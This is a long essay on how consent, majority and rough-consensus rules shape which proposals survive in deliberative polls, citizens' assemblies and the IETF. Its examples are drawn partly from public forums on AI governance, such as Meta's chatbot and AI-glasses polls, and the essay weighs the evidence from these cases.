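A correct minority does best when it can demonstrate its answer. A participant who knows that cropping an image removes a certain watermark can crop one and show the group the result. Nobody can demonstrate in an afternoon that licensing will prevent more harm than it causes. The case for licensing is closer to a hidden profile, where one person knows how it worked in aviation and another knows how small software firms operate. Discussion often fails to bring these facts together, and the experiments suggest it fails more often when everyone starts with the same opinion.

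The Asch experiments show that people are more likely to stick to a minority view when one other person shares it. Two people who favour the same option are also likely to know different reasons for it, so the group hears more of the case for that option.

A veto helps less than one might expect, because people do not always use it. In the pilot experiment, 42 groups disagreed at the start and had one member who preferred the right candidate. Each of these members could have vetoed any other candidate, but 16 of the groups still chose a wrong one, so the member who had been right must have given in.

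Even a minority that holds firm can use a veto only to block proposals. It can stop a reckless one, such as letting an AI model launch missiles, without convincing anyone. But if it correctly believes that companies need an emergency shutdown procedure, it still has to satisfy everyone who could not live with one.

The failure rates in the hidden-profile experiments probably overstate how often consent-based groups would fail to adopt options that hardly anyone minds, such as the standard form for reporting AI accidents. The groups in the pilot experiment could choose only one candidate, so an advocate had to talk the others out of their favourites. A group that decides by consent can pass several proposals, so it need not drop another proposal to adopt the form. The size of the overstatement is unknown because none of the experiments described here asked groups what their members could live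 with.

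## Deliberative polls: whether discussion moves opinion away from minority and drastic positions

If small-group discussion turns people against unpopular or drastic proposals, a consultation will tend to filter out those proposals even under majority rule. Deliberative polls can test whether it does, because participants discuss an issue in small groups but never have to agree. The polls on AI suggest that discussion does not generally turn people against unpopular proposals. But it does lead undecided people to take a side, which often increases opposition to those proposals and makes consent harder to reach.

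### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had a good opportunity to consider it. As in Taiwan, participants answer the same private questionnaire before and after a briefing, small-group discussions and a session with experts who disagree with one another. Organisers recruit a sample as close to random as they can manage, pay people to attend and assign them to small groups at random. A moderator guides the discussion lightly.

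Moderators discourage votes and shows of hands, even informal ones. If a group has to agree, its members' positions will end up closer whether or not the arguments persuaded them. People who can see which option is winning may also go along with it to finish the task. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* gives a more practical reason for not voting, which is that no political authority is waiting for the participants' judgment.

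Because the questionnaire is private, the only supporter of a licence at a table of ten can still record that view, and it counts as much as anyone else's. Comparing the two questionnaires shows the combined effect of the briefing, the experts and the discussion when nobody has a veto.

### Results from 21 polls

Fishkin and other researchers pooled the data from 21 deliberative polls. Eleven took place in the United States, five in Britain and the rest in the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria. The 5,736 participants met in 372 small groups and discussed 139 issues, which gave 2,601 combinations of one group and one issue. For each combination, the researchers put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated three changes:

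- **Convergence:** the fall in the standard deviation of the group's opinions, a measure of how spread out they are.
- **Movement to extremes:** how far the group's average moved towards the end of the scale it started nearer to.
- **Domination:** how far the group's average moved towards the initial average of its advantaged members, meaning men, the better educated or the better paid.

If people mostly seek approval and defer to confident speakers, all three should be clearly positive. They were close to zero.

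| Change | Share of cases in which it happened | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Movement to extremes | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination, depending on the type of advantage | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

The negative figure for extremes means that the average group moved slightly towards the middle, by a little less than 2.5% of the scale. The average participant's answer changed by about 20% of the scale, but many of these changes cancelled each other out.

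The study is good evidence that discussion need not drive groups to extremes, but it is weaker evidence about drastic options. An extreme here is an end of the scale, not a large departure from the status quo. Suppose one group's average support for an AI ban falls from 0.8 to 0.7, while another's rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Both groups have moved towards the middle, but the ban has lost support in the first and gained it in the second. Because the result averages such cases together, it does not show whether proposals that start with little support tend to lose more of it.

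### Like-minded groups in Colorado

Discussion had a very different effect in Colorado. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) studied 63 citizens from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Groups from each city discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to reach agreement. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

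*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that members of each camp also became more alike, even in their anonymous statements of opinion. So the participants were not just saying in public what their group wanted to hear, and the use of private questionnaires in deliberative polls cannot by itself explain why those polls turn out differently.

Mixed membership probably explains much of the contrast. In a group of liberals, most of the arguments are liberal, so each member hears new reasons for an opinion they already hold. If a population is evenly divided on an issue, a random group of ten will all be on the same side only about once in 500 times. A study of town-hall meetings with random seating also found patterns of persuasion inconsistent with the theory that small groups become more extreme.

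Briefings and experts may have a similar effect, because they supply opposing arguments that no member of the group would have made. The Colorado groups had neither, and they had no moderator to encourage a doubtful member to speak, which might have slowed the others down.

Asking a group to agree explains why its members end up with similar views better than it explains why those views are extreme. Members who have to agree must reduce their differences, but they could do so by settling on the most moderate member's view. Pressure to agree might still contribute to extreme views if it stops people from raising doubts about the winning side. In the Finnish experiment on nuclear power, though, groups that wrote a common statement differed fairly little from groups that voted by secret ballot.

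None of these studies separates the causes, and Fishkin and the other researchers list the effect of seeking consensus as an open question. A table of randomly chosen citizens that decides by consent has mixed membership, like a deliberative poll, and pressure to agree, like the Colorado groups. Its members' opinions seem more likely to converge than to become extreme. Organisers could test this by having half the tables in a deliberative poll decide by consent, then comparing the two halves' private answers.

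### Meta's forum on chatbots

Meta, which owns Facebook, has held several deliberative polls on AI with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers the first on generative AI, held in October 2023. The poll had 1,545 participants: 336 in Brazil, 402 in Germany, 414 in Spain and 393 in the United States. Another 1,108 people formed a control group. According to CDDRL, the Stanford research centre that houses the lab, the participants met in 166 groups of ten.

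The 38 proposals concerned how chatbots should treat their users. Few were drastic, and none would have stopped Meta from developing AI. But one question, about how often users should be told they are talking to a chatbot, offered options ranging from strict to lax.

| When users should get a notice (before → after) | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With every reply | 28% → 27% | 20% → 12% | 22% → 6% | 34% → 19% |
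| Periodically | 19% → 22% | 27% → 35% | 29% → 43% | 27% → 37% |
| When they register | 37% → 43% | 47% → 49% | 39% → 45% | 30% → 39% |
| Never | 12% → 4% | 4% → 3% | 5% → 5% | 6% → 3% |

In every country, the strictest and laxest options lost support and the two in between gained it, although some of the changes were tiny. Among Americans, the strictest option fell from first place to third. So discussion can move people towards milder versions of a policy without any consent rule. In this case, they may have moved because they realised that a notice with every reply would be annoying.

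Participants rated most of the other proposals from 0 to 10. Of these, letting chatbots use a person's past conversations without that person's knowledge lost the most support in all four countries, falling by 7 to 11 points. Two proposals that started with minority support gained majority support. In Spain, support for humanlike chatbots rose from 38% to 54%, the largest gain. In the United States, support for confining chatbots with an entertaining personality to that role rose from 43% to 58%.

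Such gains were fairly common. Of the 35 proposals that Americans could support or oppose, 17 began with less than 50% support. After the discussion, 10 of these had gained support and 7 had lost it. Of the 18 that began with a majority, 17 gained. Popular proposals gained support more often, but discussion did not consistently reduce support for unpopular ones. Part of the overall rise in support came from people who had first answered "don't know".

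A proposal can gain supporters without becoming easier to pass by consent. In Germany, support for letting informed users do whatever they like with chatbots, including form romantic relationships with them, rose from 26% to 37%, while opposition stayed at about 50%. The proposal moved closer to a majority, but a random table of ten would have been about as likely as before to include an opponent.

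### Opposition to AI glasses

The difference between supporters and opponents was clearer in a later forum on AI glasses, which can record and analyse what the wearer sees. In November 2025, 319 Americans took part in the forum (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

| Proposal (before → after) | Support | Opposition | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses always process the surroundings and choose what to record | 18% → 16% | 55% → 73% | 13% → 4% |
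| No rules on using glasses in public | 36% → 24% | 48% → 65% | 8% → 0% |
| People decide for themselves how to use glasses at work or school | 47% → 49% | 31% → 34% | 9% → 2% |
| Workplaces and schools decide how people can use glasses there | 63% → 80% | 21% → 9% | 7% → 2% |

The forum included 22 proposals on what glasses should record and on who should decide how people use them in public, at work or school, and in private. Seventeen began with less than 50% support. Of these, 10 gained supporters, but 15 gained opponents. The number of people who answered "don't know" fell for every proposal, so both sides could grow at once. Opposition fell for all five proposals that began with majority support.

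Under a consent rule, if every opponent objected, the chance that a table of ten would agree to let workplaces and schools decide would rise from 10% before the discussion to 41% afterward. The chance that it would agree to let people in those places decide for themselves would fall from 2.5% to 1.5%, even though that proposal gained supporters. The real chances would be higher, since not every opponent would object.

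The pattern may not be general. In the American part of the 2023 forum, opposition rose for 8 of the 13 minority proposals for which the report gives a figure. The figures for both forums are also raw changes among participants, and some of those changes might have happened without discussion.

The discussion on glasses did not favour the status quo either. The least drastic option, having no rules, lost a third of its supporters for use in public, while support for letting governments decide rose from 32% to 39%.

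### Forums on AI agents

Two other forums dealt with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes one that Meta held in October 2024, where about 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey considered 19 proposals. Another 1,000 or so people were in control groups. The participants preferred to choose actively what an agent remembers about them, and were uncomfortable with agents completing tasks in ways they could not see.

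In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a forum on AI agents that also involved Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, Cohere and DoorDash. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were more open to agents acting on their own if users had safeguards, such as having to give final approval.

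Adding a condition of this kind can make a group much more likely to consent. After the 2023 discussions, 52% of American participants opposed letting chatbots use past conversations without the user's knowledge, but only 9% opposed it if users knew and could delete their history. If every opponent objected, the first version would pass at fewer than one table in a thousand and the second at 39% of tables. A group that can amend proposals may keep part of an unpopular idea, though it may drop the part that the original supporters cared about.

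Learning about an option may also make participants more willing to accept it. CDDRL summarises an earlier deliberative poll on using AI to help decide where refugees settle, who gets parole and how to move people from welfare into work. Support for these uses rose after participants learned about them, even though giving AI a role in parole decisions is fairly drastic.

### What average ratings hide

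A proposal's average rating can fall because participants learned something or felt pressure from others, or because of regression towards the mean. Regression happens when some people give unusually high or low answers the first time, perhaps by misreading the question, and more typical answers the second time. It can look like moderation even if nobody has changed their mind.

A control group helps separate these effects, but Taiwan's assembly did not report one. In the 2023 forum, American participants' average rating for the secret use of past conversations fell by 0.97 points. It also fell by 0.37 points in the control group, so the event probably accounts for about 0.6. In Brazil, participants' ratings fell by 1.06 points while the control group's rose slightly.

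Chang and colleagues compared changes in opinion among participants with those in the control groups for 36 proposals in four countries. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 144 comparisons, while about seven would be expected by chance. The forum therefore changed some opinions but had no clear effect on most.

Even this comparison is weaker if the two groups start out different. In Germany they differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals. The largest apparent effect there, about one point, was on whether chatbots should draw mainly on sources from the user's own country. Participants started 0.7 points below the control group. Their rating then rose by 0.48 while the control group's fell by 0.53, so part of the effect may be regression to the mean in both groups.

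Comparing participants with a control group also cannot separate the effect of learning from that of social pressure, because participants encounter the briefing, the experts and the other members together. Adding a third group that only read the briefing would help. Participants learned a modest amount in 2023. The share of American participants who knew that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it produces false information rose from 34% to 50%.

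The event may also make people more favourable to the technology. Three Meta and industry forums asked participants whether AI had a positive impact on their lives, and in all ten national samples more said it did afterward than before. An advisory committee checked the briefings in the chatbot forum, and greater familiarity with AI could explain the change. But if such events generally make people more favourable to AI, proposals to restrict it may lose support for reasons unrelated to their merits.

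A stable average can be just as misleading. In the glasses forum, the average rating for requiring the glasses to ask permission before recording barely moved, from 5.57 to 5.61, but the share of supporters rose by 5 points and the share of opponents by 4. In Brazil, overall support for humanlike chatbots hardly changed in 2023, while the gap between men and women widened from 7 to 14 points. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) finds that opinion change is related to which well-reasoned arguments people take up, and argues that standard measures of polarisation may miss the resulting patterns.

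Finally, like the Taiwanese survey, these polls gave participants a fixed list of options. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. Its proposals were closer to real AI governance than those in Meta's forums, because they came from a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as housing and healthcare. But the law does not deal with generative AI, so the poll did not cover a licence for training large models.

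People can still raise other ideas during discussion. In the forum on glasses, many participants who disliked automatic recording made exceptions for emergencies and for people with disabilities. The questionnaire covered only glasses that always select what to record automatically, so it counted them as opponents and did not measure support for the exceptions.

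## Citizens' assemblies: which proposals they adopt, soften or reject

A citizens' assembly has to produce joint recommendations, whereas participants in a deliberative poll can go on disagreeing. Its members, usually 30 to 200 randomly selected people, meet over several days or weekends. Proposals that don't reach the assembly's threshold are left off its main list. Even so, climate assemblies have adopted some drastic proposals, and Austria's did so under a form of the consent rule.

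### From small groups to recommendations

The *UNDEF Handbook* (2018), a guide for the UN Democracy Fund by the newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian organisation that runs citizens' juries, sets out the usual steps. Jury members first question speakers with differing views. They then think up solutions in groups of five or six, merge the similar ones and write up the results, generally in three rounds. Facilitators keep reshuffling the groups so that a passionate few do not end up owning a proposal. Finally, the whole jury decides on each recommendation. In Tang's account of the Taiwan event, by contrast, the people in each room chose which idea to send forward.

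A proposal can become much weaker before the final decision, as members combine ideas and change the wording to win support. The handbook also suggests letting the government body that commissioned the jury comment on the draft, if the members agree, so that it can point out high costs or difficult trade-offs. Members can ignore these comments, but if they hope to influence the government, they have a reason to revise the draft in response.

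The handbook describes 80% agreement as a common threshold. newDemocracy's *What is a Citizens' Jury?* recommends this threshold for the foundation's own juries, which usually have 30 to 40 members. It adds that these juries rarely need to vote and are often unanimous.

Facilitators ask members "can I live with this recommendation?", or simply ask who can't, and count hands. Because of this wording, someone who barely tolerates a proposal counts the same as someone who loves it. Used this way, the 80% rule is a consent rule that lets up to a fifth of the members object, and it doesn't measure how many support the proposal.

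### Austria's climate council

In 2022, 84 randomly selected Austrians spent six weekends working out how the country could become climate-neutral by 2040. Their official report, the Klimarat's *Klimaneutralität bis 2040* (2022), describes the consent rule they used. In the final poll, members could agree with a recommendation, state a minor objection or state a serious one, and ten serious objections would block it.

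An objection counted as serious only if the member explained why the recommendation conflicted with the 2040 goal or with the aims the council had set itself, which were to make feasible, effective and socially just proposals. This rule is close to the sociocratic safeguard that public consultations usually lack.

Ten working groups drafted the recommendations and showed them to the whole council a month before the final poll. According to *Case Study KLIMARAT & POLIS* by Paice and Rausch, who both worked on the council's online consultation, facilitators held separate "solution dialogues" where serious objections arose. The council's report lists building renovation and the tax allowance for commuters among the disputed topics. No recommendation drew more than nine serious objections in the final poll, so all 93 passed.

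Several of the proposals were drastic. The council wanted to ban new registrations of combustion-engine cars from 2027, with one member objecting. It unanimously backed a compulsory monthly car-free day in larger cities and a special tax on the rental income of landlords who fail to carry out required renovations. Lower speed limits drew five objections, the most of any transport proposal.

In the voting model, these rules are much more lenient than strict consent at a table of ten. A jury of 35 under the 80% rule rejects a proposal if eight members object, and the Austrian council rejected one if ten members objected.

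| Objector share in the population | Table of ten passes it | Jury of 35 passes it | Council of 84 passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | Almost certain | 99% |
| 10% | 35% | 98% | 67% |
| 25% | 5.6% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 0.6% | 1% | Almost never |

Both larger bodies are much more likely than a strict table to adopt options that only a few people could not accept, such as letting the US government block a risky AI release. The AI licence from the earlier examples, with 25% objecting, would pass in about a third of juries but almost never in a body with Austria's rule.

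So it is surprising that the council passed everything, including measures that many Austrians disliked. The most likely explanation is that the council did not count personal dislike as an objection. A member who hated the thought of giving up a petrol car could not block the 2027 proposal for that reason. But members could object that a proposal was too weak. One objection to a recommendation on food prices was that it lacked a concrete mechanism and would not achieve enough.

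A rule that objections must appeal to an agreed goal protects the status quo much less when that goal requires a large change. Suppose an assembly on AI first agreed that no company should be able to release a model that helps people make biological weapons. The owner of a small software firm could then object to licensing only by arguing that it would fail to prevent such releases, or that it conflicted with another goal the assembly had adopted, such as fair competition. A sceptic would have to speak up earlier, while the assembly was choosing its goals.

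The council's boldness may have other causes. Only 145 of the 2,003 people the organisers contacted completed the questionnaire and said they wanted to take part. The organisers asked about attitudes to climate change to balance the group, but people who give up six weekends for a climate council probably care more about the subject than their neighbours. Scientists also reviewed the drafts overnight and told members whether the drafts were sufficient to reach the goal, which pushed the groups towards stronger measures.

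Some members may also have kept quiet. The plenary dealt with all 93 recommendations on one Saturday evening, which left little time to defend an objection. In a thesis on the council's limitations, Helm argues that climate assemblies need a manageable number of proposals.

The scientific committee endorsed the final package in full, which is some evidence that the consent rule did not remove the measures needed to meet the goal. Assemblies' recommendations are rarely judged by an outside standard in this way. But the committee was not an independent judge, because it had helped shape the recommendations.

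### Whether assemblies favour the status quo

On climate policy, citizens' assemblies recommend measures unlike what governments already do, which suggests that having to agree does not make them cautious. Lage, Thema and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens call for sufficiency and regulation*, searched 860 recommendations from 11 European assemblies for "sufficiency" policies. These cut consumption and production outright, for example by discouraging people from flying rather than making aircraft more efficient.

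In the eight countries that had both an assembly and a national energy and climate plan, sufficiency policies made up 40% of the assemblies' recommendations and 8% of the policies in the government plans. Regulation (laws and standards) accounted for 34% of the assemblies' sufficiency measures, compared with 11% of those in the government plans.

Part of this gap arises because governments wrote their plans to a European Union template that has chapters on efficiency and renewable energy but none on sufficiency. Some sufficiency policies, such as promoting public transport, are also mild enough that proposing them takes little courage. Lage and colleagues suggest that assembly members may be less aware of side effects than professional policymakers, and members do not have to worry about re-election. An assembly can therefore depart from the status quo because its members see something that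 politicians ignore, or because they have overlooked a side effect.

Most of these assemblies decided by majority vote. Luxembourg's used consensus and had the highest share of sufficiency policies, 63%. Austria's, the other exception, was also near the top, but so were those of France and Spain, which used majority voting. Denmark's also used majority voting and had the lowest share, 13%. Two assemblies are too few to show that consensus makes recommendations bolder, especially as Luxembourg's had only 30 members, but they do show that an assembly can make bold recommendations under a demanding decision rule.

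Members approved the sufficiency policies by 93% on average. This figure is somewhat inflated because it leaves out proposals that failed and counts Austria's and Luxembourg's recommendations as having 100% approval or close to it. Three quarters of the policies had more than 90% approval, and nine in ten had more than 70%. An 80% threshold would therefore have removed between a tenth and a quarter of them, including a tax on frequent flyers that 78% of Scotland's assembly supported.

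Ireland's assembly on abortion is a more consequential example. In 2017 its members decided by simple majority in a secret ballot. They recommended replacing the constitution's near-total ban, and 64% voted to allow abortion for any reason, most of them only up to a set stage of pregnancy. In a referendum the following year, about 66% of voters chose to remove the ban.

The assembly could not have recommended abortion without restriction as to reasons if it had required 80% support. The proposal might have passed under an 80% rule that counted everyone who could live with it, but only if nearly half of the members who did not vote for it had been willing to accept it. That seems unlikely on a question that many people see as a matter of life and death. The referendum shows that a strict threshold can remove a proposal most of the public would soon back, though it does not prove that the recommendation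 was morally right.

Assemblies also reject drastic proposals by majority vote. In 2020 France's climate convention, a body of 150 citizens, rejected a proposal to cut the standard working week from 35 hours to 28, with about 65% voting against. Of the decision rules discussed here, the proposal might have passed only under consent, and only if most of the opponents had been willing to live with it.

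Spain's climate assembly approved a similar cut, to a four-day week of 30 to 32 hours, with 93% support. The two votes are a reason not to conclude much about an option from one assembly's verdict, since the briefing, the wording and the other proposals on the list can matter as much as the option itself.

The vote on cannabis at Ireland's 2023 assembly on drugs was even closer. Legalisation lost by one vote to an approach that would treat possession mainly as a health matter. A different random draw of members could easily have reversed the result. A list of only the winning recommendations would not show how close the vote was.

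Cherry, Capstick and colleagues (2021) found in *Citizens' Climate Assemblies* that assemblies often go further than polls or politicians' assumptions would suggest. But they also found that the organisers' choices strongly influence the outcome. In the UK's climate assembly, experts wrote most of the policy options in advance, and members mainly assessed them. Sometimes members could choose only between similar options.

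The French convention gave its members more freedom to develop their own proposals, and they produced 149 measures, including strict limits on advertising. Even there, members had little scope to discuss the shape and objectives of the economy when they wanted to. CAST's *Using citizens assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025) cites recent studies arguing that how organisers present evidence and choose members can also lead an assembly to question the status quo more deeply.

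Climate assemblies may be more likely to adopt unpopular proposals than similar groups working on AI governance. Governments had usually adopted an emissions target before the members met, so doing nothing would have meant missing it. AI governance seldom has such a target, so a group can fail to agree on a licensing scheme without missing an official deadline.

### Citizens' panels on AI

Researchers in Brussels ran a citizens' jury on an AI system that would decide which households get electricity during a shortage. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) reports that the researchers told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether to use AI for this at all. The project was about AI, so a jury that rejected AI would have been of little use to it. One juror complained afterward that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary".

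So the most drastic option, which might have been the correct one, was off the agenda before anybody could object to it. When the jurors had to choose between two fictional households, they found that the decision depended so much on circumstances that their discussion pointed towards leaving some such dilemmas to people. The jury's seven principles include guaranteeing everyone's basic needs and limiting data collection, but they don't include leaving some dilemmas to people. Pop Stefanija and Heyman acknowledge that the list resembles those that experts write without consulting anyone.

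The process also narrowed the jurors' sources of knowledge. The invited experts were a computer scientist and a legal scholar. The organisers could in principle have invited members of neighbourhood energy-sharing schemes, but left them out, partly because of their own assumptions about who counts as an expert. This makes a hidden profile harder to solve, since perhaps nobody in the room knows the missing facts.

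The jury aimed for consensus. The organisers selected 20 people, of whom 14 came to the first session, 12 to the second and nine to the last. If those who left were the ones who doubted the whole idea, agreement among the remaining nine would overstate support for the principles. The article lists the principles but not any proposals the jurors rejected, so a reader cannot tell how many proposals the jurors dropped to reach consensus.

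Other panels on AI have considered broader questions. In 2023 the campaign group Connected by Data convened the People's Panel on AI, 11 members of the British public who followed events around the UK government's AI Safety Summit and then made recommendations. In 2024 the Belgian government asked a panel of 60 citizens for their views on AI in the European Union.

The effect of a voting threshold depends on the size of such panels. Under an 80% rule, three dissenters could block a proposal in a panel of 11, while it would take 13 in a panel of 60. The larger panel would be less likely to reject a widely acceptable option because the draw happened to select too many opponents.

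California's government opened its consultation to every resident instead of selecting people at random. The state launched the AI round of its Engaged California programme in May 2026 and published a report that October. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), which carries the governor's announcement, three themes drew the most support:

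- making AI companies accountable for harm they cause
- protecting people and the environment from AI's use of resources
- setting rules on where and how people can use AI safely

The announcement gives no vote figures or threshold and does not mention any rejected ideas. Few people seem likely to object to themes this broad. Someone who wants companies to publish a yearly safety report and someone who wants them to pay for every harm can both support "accountability". Participants did make more specific suggestions, such as testing models for bias before release. When organisers group such suggestions into themes, the details of the drastic ones may be lost without anyone vetoing them.

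### Minority reports and votes on a joint statement

The newDemocracy handbook allows an assembly to publish failed recommendations in a minority report, which states clearly that they fell short of the required support. At least 10% of the members, and preferably more, should back each point in the report.

In a jury of 35, that means four people. If 20% of the population favours an option, there is a 94% chance that at least four members favour it at the start. The chance falls to 47% if the share is 10%, and to about 10% if it is 5%. Supporters can persuade others during the discussion, but they can also give up. A minority report is therefore a poor safeguard for an option that hardly anyone has thought of, though it works well for one that a sizeable minority wants.

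If an option qualifies, the report preserves its wording and the reasons for it. A minister who likes the option can quote them, and if the minority later turns out to be right, nobody has to reconstruct its argument from memory. But the report also records that most of a representative group declined to recommend the option after weeks of study, and an opponent can quote that. Whether this helps the option depends on whether anyone in power was already looking for a reason to consider it.

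Austria's council instead published an appendix of the serious objections to recommendations that passed. For example, one member said a ban on destroying food should apply only to harvested crops, because farmers may have good reasons, such as bad weather, to leave a crop unharvested. This objection could help a ministry improve the measure, but the appendix does not record ideas that the working groups had already dropped.

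Alfred Moore, a political theorist, and Kieran O'Doherty, a psychologist, propose using a vote to make dissent visible in groups that seek consensus. The group first discusses an issue and drafts a joint statement. Members then vote on whether they accept it as the group's position, even if it is not their first choice. Those who refuse explain why, and the report includes the vote count and their reasons.

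In the licensing example, the report would show nine members accepting the proposal and one refusing, along with that member's reason. A single objector can no longer remove the proposal, and the majority cannot present it as unanimous. Members who would have stayed silent also have to take a position when they vote, which addresses hasty consensus.

Members who dislike a proposal may still vote to accept it because they consider the process fair, and a reader could mistake their votes for support. Organisers could distinguish acceptance from support by asking members privately both whether they favour a proposal and whether they could live with it.

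Neither method recovers an idea that disappears during drafting, unless the assembly also publishes the ideas that its small groups first produced.

### What governments do with the recommendations

Governments filter an assembly's recommendations a second time, without needing anyone's consent. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the French convention's proposals "without filter", but then rejected three of the 149 outright, including a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h and a tax on company dividends. Cherry and colleagues report that measures on carbon footprints and imported emissions, which were influential in the convention's final report, were not fully included in the subsequent climate bill. But Lage and colleagues cite an assessment that France had implemented or was planning most of the recommendations. Both can be true if the government adopted many proposals in a weaker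 form.

In Ireland, politicians softened the citizens' assembly's abortion proposals before the public voted. A majority of the assembly had supported allowing abortion for social and economic reasons later in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee dropped that proposal and recommended allowing abortion for any reason up to 12 weeks, which became the basis of the law.

Austria's environment ministry responded to the climate council in November 2022, according to *Proposals on climate policy in Austria*. The University of Graz's *Climate protection needs broad acceptance* reports that Birgit Bednar-Friedl, who co-chaired the council's scientific committee, later said the project had been enormously important even though many recommendations had "not yet been taken up". Lage and colleagues note that officials in Austria and Scotland turned down some proposals, saying a higher level of government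 was responsible for them.

The Computational Democracy Project, which develops the software used for the Austrian council's online consultation, calls the national impact of Europe's climate assemblies "unimpressive" but says that towns and cities have begun to respond to the assemblies' recommendations.

The resulting laws alone make these assemblies seem far more cautious than they were. Austria's 2027 deadline for combustion engines passed under a consent rule with one objection, so its absence from Austrian law reflects the government's decisions rather than the rule.

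## Organisations that decide by consent

A citizens' assembly usually disbands once it has reported, so its members never return to a proposal they blocked. Engineers, congregations, firms and governments have used forms of consent for decades or longer, and some of their records show what later happened to options that did not get consent.

### The Internet Engineering Task Force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that computers use to exchange data. It has no formal membership, so nobody could say who would be entitled to vote. Its working group chairs instead look for rough consensus, which means that the group has answered every objection, though not necessarily to the objector's satisfaction. In meetings, the chairs sometimes ask each side to hum so they can gauge support without counting votes.

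Resnick explains the reasoning in RFC 7282, the 2014 guide to the practice, with the example of a chair who asks whether everyone is OK with data format A. Several people object. Even more object when the chair asks about format B, and the group appears deadlocked. But the chair has asked for approval, and almost every engineering choice gives up something that somebody wanted. A better question is "Can anyone not live with choice A?", because it tends to draw out only the people who think format A cannot work. The chair then asks for their reasons so that the group can check whether they are right.

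Haug's activist facilitators asked nearly the same question and got hasty consensus. The difference is in the chair's duty afterward. Resnick describes a participant who still thinks a proposal is seriously flawed but is too tired to argue and tells the others, "Forget it, do what you want". Resnick considers this capitulation, though a chair looking for agreement might record it as agreement. The group still has to deal with the flaw. Trading objections is worse, because if two people each stop objecting to the other's proposal, the standard ends up with two flaws.

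The number of people on each side matters little. Suppose 100 participants favour a new protocol, and five warn that it will congest the network because it can't slow down when traffic is heavy. If nobody responds to that warning, another hundred messages saying that the document is ready would not create even rough consensus. The group may decide that the problem is not worth fixing, but only after considering it.

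Resnick also gives an example with the numbers reversed. Half a dozen experts have written a protocol, and one of them wants to replace a well-known algorithm with a more elegant one that runs especially well on their own hardware. The others reply that the existing algorithm works and carries less risk. The dissenting expert then recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to post messages supporting the new algorithm. The chair asks each of them for any information the group has not considered, and nobody answers. The chair may then declare rough consensus against the hundred, although Resnick admits that this is probably the hardest decision a chair can face and that an appeal would be very difficult to sort out.

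The rule in this second case is unusual among those considered so far because it lets a small group with the better argument adopt something over many objectors. Under the consent rule, any one of the hundred could have stopped it. But the hundred were asking for the newer, riskier algorithm, so the example shows a minority defending the cautious choice. A minority that wanted something drastic would have to answer many more objections.

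### How the IETF might overrule a good objection

Wrong objections are fairly easy to handle in principle, but objections that identify a real problem the group cannot fix are difficult. Two drafts from 2026, neither of which has formal standing in the IETF yet, differ on how to treat these difficult objections.

In Nottingham and Resnick's *Making Decisions in the IETF*, published in July 2026, a chair either upholds a persistent objection, which blocks the proposal, or discounts it because it is incoherent, repeats an old point or has already been answered. Their August revision, *Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups* (2026), also lets the chair find that an objection is "outweighed", meaning that the objector is right about the problem but every alternative is worse.

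In the licensing example, suppose the nine supporters concede that a licence will drive some small software firms out of the market, and that any exemption would leave a dangerous loophole. Under consent, the licence fails. Under the July draft, the chair would have to decide whether conceding the point counts as addressing it. Under the August draft, the chair could let the licence through, but would have to explain why and name the alternatives the group had compared, which always include dropping the disputed element and postponing the decision.

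Nottingham and Resnick acknowledge that the definitions of consensus used by international standards bodies such as ISO would not permit this, because a well-founded objection remains. The August draft therefore gives a correct but contested proposal a better chance than ordinary consensus does. It also gives the chair more power, so chairs should not rule on their own proposals.

The August draft is weaker than the 2014 guide in one respect. It treats an objection as settled if the objector "declines to press it further", even if nothing in the proposal has changed, which sounds a lot like the capitulation Resnick warned about. The draft partly makes up for this by not counting silence as assent where people have disagreed. The chair has to ask the dissenters whether they can live with the outcome, though a participant who is worn out may well say yes.

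Nottingham (2024), in *Consensus in Internet Standards*, calls the extreme form of this problem "consensus by exhaustion". People who can keep arguing get their way because everybody else tires of waiting, and the results favour those most invested in the work over the wider community. In a group writing AI standards, those people would probably include employees whose companies pay them to attend.

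The same article describes the rules of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for web pages. Under those rules, dissenters cannot stop the work merely by saying they cannot live with a decision. Groups should also favour the proposal that draws the weakest objections over one that most people like but a few strongly oppose. This resembles consent, but groups compare the objections to several proposals instead of letting any one objection end the discussion.

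People who cannot agree on an option can sometimes agree on how to decide. Engineers working on HTTP/2, a standard for loading web pages, went back and forth on a few questions, realised they did not know enough to choose, and agreed to abide by a coin flip. A small group discussing AI could likewise consent to let an expert panel or a majority settle a question, so that failing to agree would not automatically preserve the status quo.

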